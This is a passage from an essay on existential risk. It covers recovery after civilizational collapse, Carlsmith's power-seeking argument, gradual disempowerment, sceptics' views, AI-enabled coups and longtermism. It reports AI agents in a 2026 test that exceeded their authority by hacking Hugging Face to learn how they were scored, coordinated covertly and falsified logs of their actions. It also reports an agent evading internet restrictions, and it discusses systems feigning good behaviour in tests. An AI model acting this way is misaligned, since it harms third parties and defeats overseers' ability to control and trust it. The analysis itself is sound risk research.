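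A catastrophe might also have benefits. Beckstead's doubts about its value as a warning apply to any level 1 event, since people tend to prepare for the kind of disaster they have just suffered. He also argues that modern progress has been good on balance, though some people think it has done more harm than good because of its effects on animals, the environment and traditional cultures. In his view, there are far less harmful ways to correct the faults of progress than hundreds of millions of deaths.

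A disaster might set industry back further than science and social progress, in which case humanity would be more mature by the time it reached advanced AI. Beckstead doubts this because it is hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance, when nobody knows what work it will require. He thinks the character of the people and institutions in charge matters more. He admits that his overall judgement would be hard to justify formally.

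### Whether the survivors would die out

Luisa Rodriguez, whose work the Forethought Foundation funded, has made the most detailed attempt to work out what would happen to the survivors. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), she defines collapse as the failure of almost all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and government, for more than six months. She considers three disasters and asks whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation if no second catastrophe followed.

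| Initial deaths | People left at first | Other damage | Her guess at how many would survive the aftermath | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to buildings or climate | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and a severe nuclear winter, after a war that also used biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

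In the mildest case, she doesn't expect civilization to collapse everywhere, so the table's number for that case applies only if it does. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors. A population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough to revive the species, but a drought or a failed harvest could easily wipe out a small group.

Most people today could not feed themselves without shops. Rodriguez acknowledges this problem, citing European explorers, such as the members of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, who starved in places where local people lived well. But perhaps one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and everyone else would have knives, matches, stored food and books. She estimates that the supplies left behind would last billions of people several months to a year. After many of them had starved or killed one another,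 the rest might have enough for a year to a decade or more, giving them time to learn to farm and fish.

Rodriguez's other main argument is that survivors would be scattered. If n separate groups each have an independent chance p of dying out, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. If 800,000 people lived in 800 groups of a thousand, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all would die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of ten thousand, it would be 0.99^80, or 45%. Rodriguez considers 99% far too pessimistic for groups that large. At 90%, the chance that all 80 die out falls to about one in 5,000.

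These numbers depend heavily on the groups' fates being independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that they would not be entirely independent. A nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, and survivors might all end up in the few regions where crops still grew. If there were a 5% chance that a further disaster would wipe out every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. She also reports spending only about an hour on some of the questions, including whether such a small population could withstand natural disasters.

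Readers criticised the analysis from both sides. One thought the first case could hardly lead to collapse, because if half the population died, the survivors would need half as much food and fuel and could run the best half of the farms, oil wells and power plants. Another replied that frightened workers might stay at home during a pandemic that deadly, and that the army could not replace them. A third expected survivors to recover old weapons before they restored law and order, and to fight for revenge even when there was enough food. The first reader thought the real danger of extinction was future wars with far larger arsenals, in which robots might hunt down survivors.

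### What cities did after disasters

Historical evidence on recovery comes mostly from single cities or regions. The largest case, the Black Death, killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352 but left buildings and tools intact. In *Pandemics and Cities* (2022), Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama compared 165 cities that contained about 60% of western Europe's urban population in 1300.

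The comparison works only if the worst-hit cities weren't already different from the others. Jedwab and colleagues found that death rates weren't clearly related to a city's size or access to trade, and that cities with high and low mortality had grown at similar rates before the plague. Much depended on luck. Infected ships happened to stop at Messina in Sicily, and cities the disease reached sooner suffered more because it was deadliest at first. Venice lost about 60% of its people and Milan about 15%.

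Each additional percentage point of Black Death mortality was associated with 0.87 points less city growth between 1300 and 1400, so cities had recovered very little by 1400. The effect was 0.28 points between 1300 and 1500, and it had disappeared by 1600. These estimates imply that a city with Venice's death rate would have grown 39 points less by 1400 than a similar city with Milan's, and 13 points less by 1500. On average, cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries, and Europe as a whole had done so by 1600. Cities on coasts, rivers and trade routes grew fastest.

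Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) studied a much faster kind of destruction, the Allied bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War. They treated the bombing as a sudden shock to the cities' relative sizes, and used population records from the Stone Age onwards to see what normally determined where people lived. They found that the bombing had no lasting effect on the size of cities. Their *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004) examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities, and found that a city typically recovered its share of the country's manufacturing as well as its population. However, according to *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a Broadstreet blog post on the firebombing of Tokyo, modest inequalities caused by the bombing were still visible decades later, although the city as a whole had prospered.

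Both studies compare places that suffered more with places that suffered less, so they would have had no differences to measure if every city had lost exactly 40% of its people. A ruined city can catch up by attracting people from elsewhere, which shows that its location is still useful but not that a whole civilization would regrow. Japanese cities also had an intact countryside around them and a rich foreign power that wanted the country to recover.

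The Black Death is a better guide to recovery without outside help, since no unaffected continent came to Europe's aid. It also provides some evidence that widespread losses are worse than isolated ones. Jedwab and colleagues estimate that a city where 10% of people died was 8.7% smaller 50 years later, but 11.5% smaller if the surrounding region had also lost 10%. A city whose neighbours had also suffered had fewer places to trade with and draw people from.

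Medieval Europe, however, was a simpler society. Most survivors already knew how to produce food, and few depended on parts from another continent. Modern systems save money by sharing reserves, which can spread a failure. In one experiment that Rodriguez cites, participants each managed an imaginary company that supplied power to ten cities. Those who could shift surplus power between cities were 35 times more likely to suffer a failure in all ten, because they kept smaller reserves in each. Historical recoveries are good evidence that people can repopulate ruined places, but much weaker evidence that they could restart a global economy.

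### How long rebuilding might take

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) considers a worse outcome in which survivors lose industry and farming altogether. Farming would probably return quickly, since people in several regions invented it independently within about 5,000 years of one another, once the climate had settled after the last ice age.

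Industry is harder to predict because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think that Britain needed a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonies and a taste for invention. Rodriguez's best guess is that getting from farming to industry would take 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. If only one history in ten would have produced industry as early as Britain did, the average wait rises to about 90,000 years.

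The second attempt would start with ruins to study and books to read. Rodriguez estimates how much each difference would speed up progress:

| What would be different the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but many leftover materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
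| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster, which reduces 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700. The pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the speedup comes from the fourth row, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the second attempt could be between half as fast and nine times as fast as the first, and her best guess would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

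She then compares these times with the risk of extinction from natural causes. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk below one in 870,000 a year, which gives humanity at least a 97% chance of lasting until it recovers. That estimate excludes the dangers Beckstead fears during a stall. If weapons added a risk of one in 10,000 a year, humanity would have about a 69% chance of lasting 3,700 years and less than a 4% chance of lasting 33,000. Subsistence farmers probably couldn't maintain such weapons for long, so the extra risk would be greatest soon after the collapse and again as industry returned.

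Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and warned when she published it that parts were probably wrong. She had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Fuel and metal the second time

Early industry used coal and ores that were easy to reach, and people have already mined many of the best deposits. Beckstead worries that a civilization whose progress stalled for a long time could use up the remaining fossil fuels before it found substitutes. Its descendants might then be unable to repeat the steps that led to modern technology, even if they knew them.

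Rodriguez thinks there is enough fuel for at least one recovery. In 2018, the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors wouldn't need advanced technology to reach coal at the surface, though they couldn't mine it that fast without modern machines. They could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and is renewable wherever forests can regrow. A smaller population would also have more fuel and land per person.

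Producing energy on the modern scale would still be difficult. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill produced a little over 50,000 a year. To match European use, survivors would need almost one such windmill per person. Hydroelectric dams can produce far more, but only in suitable places. A society with little coal could probably industrialize, but it might be slow to do so and stay poor for longer.

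The dispute is different for metals, because people don't destroy metal when they use it. Survivors could melt down abandoned cars and buildings, which would be much easier than smelting ore, and would need to relearn mining only when the scrap ran out. Sulfur, which chemists need to make sulfuric acid for fertilizers and batteries, would be harder to get because earlier generations have taken most of the easily accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors could extract it from pyrite instead, but they would have to know more chemistry. The remaining sources of many other materials also often require more knowledge to use than the original ones did.

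Resource depletion therefore seems more likely to delay a first recovery than to prevent it. The later civilization collapses, the less coal will be left near the surface, but better solar and wind technology might make up for that if enough people still knew how to build it. Rodriguez is much less sure that there would be enough resources for repeated recoveries.

### Recovering technology and recovering values

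Europe had regained its population by 1600, but its society was different from that of 1340. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Koyama, Johnson and Jedwab link the plague to the end of serfdom in western Europe, weaker religious authority and stronger states. Wages rose after the plague, but the increase lasted in only some parts of the continent. Measuring recovery by city size would miss these changes.

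A civilization that recovered from a modern catastrophe might have our technology without our politics or morals. Rodriguez expects many institutions and values to survive, because religious norms and forms of government have often outlived the technology of their time. Beckstead is less confident, because he thinks democracy, tolerance and the abolition of slavery may have depended on conditions that nobody understands well enough to recreate.

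The values of a recovered civilization could matter more than whether industry returns. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of ending technological civilization for good, and a civilization that recovers has a 20% chance of ending up with values that make its future half as good. The expected loss from worse values is 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 9.8% of the future's value, nearly five times the 2% expected loss from permanent collapse. But if the new values were equally likely to make the future better by the same amount, the expected loss from changed values would be zero. The argument therefore depends on present values being better than the ones survivors would probably adopt.

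## AI takeover and the question of who directs the future

After a pandemic or a war, the survivors might have to rebuild civilization before anyone could direct it. An AI takeover could leave power stations, factories and laboratories running and change only who controls them. The long-run damage would depend on the goals of the AI systems in control. Those systems might never lose power, since AI systems able to take control of the world could probably also preserve their goals.

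### The argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for takeover into six premises about the years before 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain by controlling people.

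| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
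| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises look more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, because companies are competing to build AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. If both premises were certain, his probabilities for the other four would multiply to about 10%.

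Developers want such systems mainly because they would be useful. Someone who wants a disease cured or a company run wants a system that can work out the steps and take them. Carlsmith would be substantially reassured if narrower tools could do these jobs equally well. Progress in AI could also lead to further progress. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI can help researchers build better AI, and that profits from AI can pay for more research.

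Carlsmith calls a system misaligned if it competently pursues something its designers did not intend. A trading program that steals money may be misaligned, but one that loses money because it misjudges a share price is just mistaken. Designers could create misaligned systems by accident, because current training methods reward measurable behaviour but don't let designers choose the goal behind it. A system that aims to help people might behave identically in training to one that aims to get high ratings from them.

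Most misaligned goals would not threaten the world by themselves. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. It would be much more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to help it plan, or stopped its operators from taking back the grid. It would have a reason to do both, because more computers would help it serve its favoured town and it would need the grid to serve that town at all.

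The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because power gives an agent more options. Suppose that 100 outcomes are possible and an agent is equally likely to prefer any one of them. If it can bring about 10 of them, there is a 10% chance that its favourite is among them, and this rises to 60% if it can bring about 60. An agent can therefore have a reason to seek power without hating anyone or valuing power for its own sake.

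An incentive to seek power does not always lead to an attempt. A system's goals might extend only to the next hour, or its chance of success might be too low. Carlsmith put only a 40% probability on the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, partly because developers might make a lot of progress by penalising every attempt to gain power that they observe. Developers also need a system to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every possible one. But nobody can list those situations in advance, especially if AI is changing the world quickly.

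Few companies would release a system that was visibly trying to seize power, so Carlsmith expects dangerous systems to be useful and to behave well in tests. He compares them to chimpanzees genetically engineered to be cleverer than humans, which scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food for designing vaccines and military strategies. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people, and would take power if it got them more food. Even if everyone knew this, a government facing a pandemic or a company losing to its competitors would be tempted to use them, and would give them a little more influence each time. A capable AI system might also behave well in tests in order to be released.

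### Warnings and correction

A takeover also requires people to fail to stop it. The first systems to seek power will probably be weak and clumsy, and Carlsmith calls their failures "warning shots". People could respond by withdrawing products, passing laws and signing agreements, much as the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and scientists have mostly refused to clone humans. The AI systems would need money, computers, and workers or robots, and they would face defences that included other AI systems. Civilization could easily survive a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the $160 billion or so that Hurricane Katrina cost.

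Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings might not be enough. Developers may correct a system's behaviour without correcting its goal. For example, if they punish lies in training, they may teach the system to tell only the lies they won't catch. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will notice, so incidents could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. And the least cautious developers might carry on despite the warnings, which would pressure others to do the same. Warnings have not been enough to get governments to solve climate change, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s.

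The argument holds even if AI capability rises gradually and no single system dominates. Many AI systems could compete for power while excluding humans, just as human governments compete without giving chimpanzees a say. Speed still matters, because people would have time to learn from early failures if capability rose slowly, but might get only one serious warning if it rose very fast.

### Losing influence without a seizure

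AI systems could also come to run the world without any of them trying to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that economies, states and cultures cannot currently work without people, and so have to serve them reasonably well. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed, since a government cannot entirely ignore the citizens who pay its taxes and serve in its army. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society in which most people were unnecessary.

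Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI systems could do nearly all work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and so would the spending they pay for. Firms would also hand decisions to AI, because waiting for human approval would make them slower than their rivals. People would have less reason to train for jobs they expected to lose, which would speed up the shift to AI. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to win support for further automation.

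People might not resist losing economic control to AI systems, because they could be getting richer. Suppose humans directed all the spending in an economy of 100 units, and later directed only 10% of the spending in an economy of 2,000. They would have 200 units to spend, twice as much as before, but AI systems would decide how the other 90% was spent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which they think could end in human extinction, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities in an apparently rich economy.

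The argument explains why people would lose bargaining power better than it explains why they would never use the power they still had. Humans would begin the process owning the companies and commanding the armies. If their AI systems did what they were told, voters and owners could ask them for warnings and for help sharing out the profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat such efforts, because firms and countries that kept humans in charge would fall behind. They therefore think aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. If they are right, the outcome depends mostly on coordination. A few great powers able to enforce agreements with one another could probably stop the process, but dozens that distrusted one another might not.

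*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for combining uninterrupted technological progress with a gradual loss of human power. Mass unemployment might cause political upheaval long before AI systems could do without people. The upheaval could slow AI progress, but it could also give someone an opportunity to seize power.

Gradual disempowerment might not count as a takeover, because people would have agreed to many of the steps, but it could have the same result for the distant future.

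### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from developing products and getting them adopted. A model can do well in tests and still make a poor product. Hospitals, courts and banks change slowly even when the product is good, so an AI capability in a laboratory is still far from giving AI power over the world.

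Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people will decide how much power AI systems get. Before an organisation trusts a system with an important task, it will normally have seen how the system handles less important ones. A system that took its instructions far too literally, or grabbed resources it did not need, would fail at those earlier tasks and not be given more important ones. Organisations can also restrict what a system may access, monitor it, and keep a way to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work. They would rather governments prepare society to withstand many kinds of failure than design policy around a superintelligence that may never exist.

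Carlsmith has more general doubts about his argument. It describes a very specific way the future could go, and descriptions like that are usually wrong. Most of the people he has discussed it with were also already worried about AI.

The sceptics make a good case against a takeover soon after the first very capable system appears. They respond less well to the dangerous cases Carlsmith describes, in which systems pass their tests and take power later. A good record in small matters is weak evidence about a system that behaves well only while people are watching it. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum reply, adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but later stop resembling those of past technologies. AI systems already do some of the research on better AI, whereas electricity could not do research on better generators.

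Much depends on whether organisations maintain the controls that the sceptics describe. In 2026, several of those controls failed.

### The agent incidents of 2026

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in their instructions, but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. An incident in July 2026 came closer to being one. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks on assigned targets, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

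OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

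Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. At least one agent refused to take part. In reasoning quoted in a reader's comment on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, it described the activity as malicious.

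The incident is good evidence that agents can exceed their authority on a large scale without anyone telling them to. They sought access and information because these were useful for a narrow goal, as we would expect from Carlsmith's argument. They also cooperated and tried to hide what they were doing. Most went ahead even when they knew an action was out of bounds.

The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents seem to have been trying to get a score on a test, with no plan for lasting control of anything. OpenAI had set them to work on cyberattacks, so hacking was a likely way for them to misbehave. The attack wound down when many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face disclosed it within days. To take over the world, AI systems would have to hold out against governments that knew what was happening and kept trying to stop them.

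The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries to examine whether particular training reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would be better evidence about takeover than the number of agents involved.

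One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last. This fits Carlsmith's fear that more capable systems will misbehave less visibly.

OpenAI's response gives the sceptics some support, because a warning led the company to give up time and probably revenue. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

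The first round of corrections was not enough. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The pauses were voluntary and did not oblige any competitor to stop.

### Whether people would survive

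A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. MacAskill estimates that if humans were disempowered, the chance that they would still exist after 2100 would be above 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect no survivors.

AI systems might kill people during a takeover because people could fight back or build a rival AI. Later, the systems might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, for example by covering it with factories and power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have strange goals that don't involve people, so it would have no reason to leave people the land and energy they need.

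The main reason to expect humans to survive an AI takeover is that sparing them would eventually require only a tiny share of the AI systems' resources. A civilization that used all the Sun's energy could leave the Earth its sunlight by giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of its supply. AI systems that cared about people even slightly might do that.

AI systems that slightly prefer human survival might still prefer to use the energy it requires for something else. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes other cases in which AI systems might refuse to make a small sacrifice to keep humans alive. An impatient system might object to a month's delay much more than to losing a millionth of its eventual resources. Systems in an industrial race might all refuse to slow down to protect people, each for fear of falling behind. Redwood Research points out that impatience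 would also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient system would gain less from it and be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

Sparing people would take the largest share of the AI civilization's resources at the beginning, when it had only the Earth's. People who survived the first few decades might then be fairly safe, perhaps in a comfortable reserve. That would save billions of lives, but the survivors would have no influence outside the reserve.

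### How good an AI civilization would be

After a takeover, an AI civilization would probably continue and grow whether or not people survived. MacAskill concludes in his Forethought essay that the long-run case against takeover therefore depends on judging that this civilization would be worse than a human one, so people who think we can predictably influence only whether civilization survives cannot make that case.

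After an AI takeover, a replacement for human civilization would be almost certain, so the earlier formula for the value of preventing extinction reduces to about

100 × (1 − r)

where r is the AI civilization's value as a fraction of human civilization's. If the AI civilization would be 90% as good, preventing the takeover is worth only 10 units. If it would be better, the long-run value of prevention is negative, although a takeover could still be a terrible wrong to the people alive at the time.

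Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives the best-known reason to expect r to be near zero. He argues that human values have many parts, and that losing just one could remove nearly everything worthwhile from the future. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of monotony might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. A mind that did not value conscious experience might fill the universe with machines that made brilliant discoveries but felt nothing.

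Carlsmith examined this claim in *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024). He takes fragility to mean that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when pursued to an extreme. Two architects with slightly different tastes might each enjoy living in a city the other designed, but they might disagree much more if each could arrange every atom in a galaxy as he liked. Fragility would therefore be less of a concern if nobody pushed any set of values that far. Carlsmith is not convinced, however, that dividing power among many AI systems would help if none of them had the right values.

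He also separates the value of the future after a takeover from an AI system's reasons to attempt one. A system that could take over easily and safely might do so even if its values differed very little from ours. If it faced a serious risk of failure, fragility would matter more, because the system would have more to gain if a future run by humans looked almost worthless to it. Credible promises to share power could reduce that gain.

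Fragility also creates a problem for people who want humans to stay in control. If small differences in values ruin the future, most futures run by humans would also look nearly worthless to anyone who didn't share the rulers' exact values, because humans disagree with one another. If a typical human future would achieve 10% of the best possible value and a typical AI future 1%, preventing a takeover would make the future ten times as valuable, but 90% of the possible value would still be lost.

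AI rule might turn out well if very intelligent minds all discovered the same moral truths and acted on them, though Carlsmith doubts they would. If engineers built a system to lose at chess and then made it more intelligent, he would not expect it to decide that it ought to win or to reduce poverty. The outcome might also be better if AI systems led happy conscious lives, or shared some human values because they had learned so much from people. Carlsmith still thought it 95% likely that unintentionally and permanently losing human control to AI would be an existential catastrophe.

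In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes an AI system whose welfare matters from one that would be a good successor to humanity. A system might be able to suffer, and so deserve protection, but still do nothing worthwhile with the universe. Christiano thinks some systems might be good successors even if nobody had aligned them with human wishes. If researchers knew what those systems were like, developers who could not solve alignment would have a better fallback than an arbitrary AI. He considers the question of which unaligned systems would be good successors one of the most valuable for moral philosophers to work on.

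Nobody knows how to recognise a good successor, or even which AI systems have welfare. Staying in control therefore has option value, because people could still share power with AI systems later. Carlsmith, who takes a similar view, does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule AI systems. He thinks sharing power with them may turn out to be the right path, provided humanity chooses it knowingly. As with extinction, the option has little value if the people who hold it would never use it.

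### When people use AI to take over

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine a different route to permanent rule in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A head of government, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might need hardly anyone's help to seize power if AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army and government later adopted. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, develop weapons and attack computer networks. To guard against this, Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties,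 and several independent groups to have access to the best systems.

A coup of this kind and an AI takeover would both make human cooperation unnecessary, and some precautions would help against both. For example, an audit that could detect a secret loyalty to a person might also detect a misaligned goal. But while progress on alignment makes AI systems less likely to seize power for themselves, it could make them more dependable tools for a coup, unless their training gave them limits that no leader could remove.

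It is hard to say whether a takeover by a human dictator or by an AI system would be worse. A dictator would probably want other people around and might enjoy friendship, music or admiration, so some of what people value would be more likely to survive. But a dictator might be cruel, whereas an AI system with goals unrelated to people would have less reason to hurt them for the sake of it. An AI system might also have kept some of the honesty and kindness its developers tried to teach it, although one that had seized power would not have learned everything they intended.

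Suppose a free human civilization would be worth 100 units. A dictatorship has a 70% chance of being worth 20 and a 30% chance of causing so much suffering that it is worth −40, while an AI civilization would certainly be worth 0. The dictatorship is slightly better on average, at 2 units, but people who prioritize preventing suffering would prefer the AI civilization.

A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to control those systems. Misaligned systems could then keep the power for themselves. Preventing coups would therefore be worthwhile even for someone worried only about AI takeover.

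## Whether the effects of present action last or wash out

A pandemic, a war or an AI takeover might determine who rules, or whether anyone is left to rule, for millions of years. But people today can improve the distant future by trying to prevent one only if their work changes the odds and that change lasts.

### The argument from persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, set out the long-run argument in detail. It needs four premises:

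1. The future may contain a vast number of people.
2. Some conditions of the world are persistent states. Once the world is in one, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long.
3. Some persistent states are much better than others.
4. The world has not yet settled into any of these states but may do so in the foreseeable future, and people now can make it more likely to settle into a better one.

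The fourth premise is that present action can affect the long-run trajectory. Someone could accept the other three and still think the outcome is already close to certain, or that it depends on events nobody alive can influence.

Thornley's *Summary* of the paper illustrates the first premise. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth should stay habitable, with ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future people is at least

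0.001 × 10,000,000 centuries × 10,000,000,000 = 10^14

Space settlement and conscious digital minds could make the number of future lives far larger, and the largest scenarios account for most of the average. Even a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds about 10^32 lives to it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate and repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14 for readers who distrust speculative scenarios.

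For comparison with the near future, they use anti-malaria nets, which save about one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table shows how many lives they think $100 would save or add in expectation.

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
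| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate of the future, only the AI work beats malaria nets, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They think both figures are conservative but acknowledge having no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

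### How quickly effects fade

Most actions stop making a predictable difference fairly soon. Greaves and MacAskill call the general claim the "washing-out hypothesis" and accept that it is true of some decisions, but deny that it is true of every option open to a whole society. Even if nobody now knows of a project with lasting benefits, a government could fund research to find one, or invest the money until somebody does. The sceptic therefore has to believe that no such project exists and that nobody is likely to discover one.

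The predictable part of an action's effects fades over time, even when the effects themselves last. Delaying a stranger by a minute could change which child they later conceive, and so who is alive in every later century. But nobody can predict whether that change will be for the better, so it adds nothing to the expected value of delaying them.

There are good reasons to think that predictions quickly become unreliable. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that political and economic experts often forecast only slightly better than chance, and that forecasts get worse over longer periods. Small differences in a complex society may grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. He also finds few examples of people correctly predicting the effects of their actions even a few centuries later. The forecasting evidence mostly covers years or decades, so we can learn little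 from it directly about millennia, but it gives no reason to expect better forecasts over that span.

Tarsney thinks ignorance is a more serious obstacle to improving the distant future than lack of power. He imagines a person with ordinary physical abilities who knows the objective probability of every consequence of every possible action. That person could write a book of instructions for the world's most important people and institutions, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it, and could almost certainly improve the distant future. The rest of us might have equally good actions available but be unable to identify them.

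In Tarsney's account, an attempt to make a lasting difference has to meet four conditions. The state people want to bring about must be better than the alternative, and they must be able to make it more likely. The better state must last. The worse state must also be one that would have lasted, because otherwise the improvement would have happened anyway. It is easy to make a lasting difference if it doesn't have to be a good one. A person who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, but nobody will be better off for it.

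Tarsney models the fading of an action's effects with what he calls exogenous nullifying events, after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether the action succeeded. If people prevent a catastrophe that would have ended civilization, a later one might end it anyway. If they fail, another intelligent species might eventually build a new civilization. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt).

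In the simplest case, an action raises the probability of a better state by one in 1,000, and the better state is worth one extra unit of value in each year that it lasts. The expected benefit in year t is 0.001 × e^(−rt). Adding up all the years gives

total benefit = 0.001 / r

| Rate of nullifying events | Chance the effect survives 1,000 years | Chance it survives 10,000 years | Total benefit |
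|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 0.005% | Almost zero | 0.1 units |
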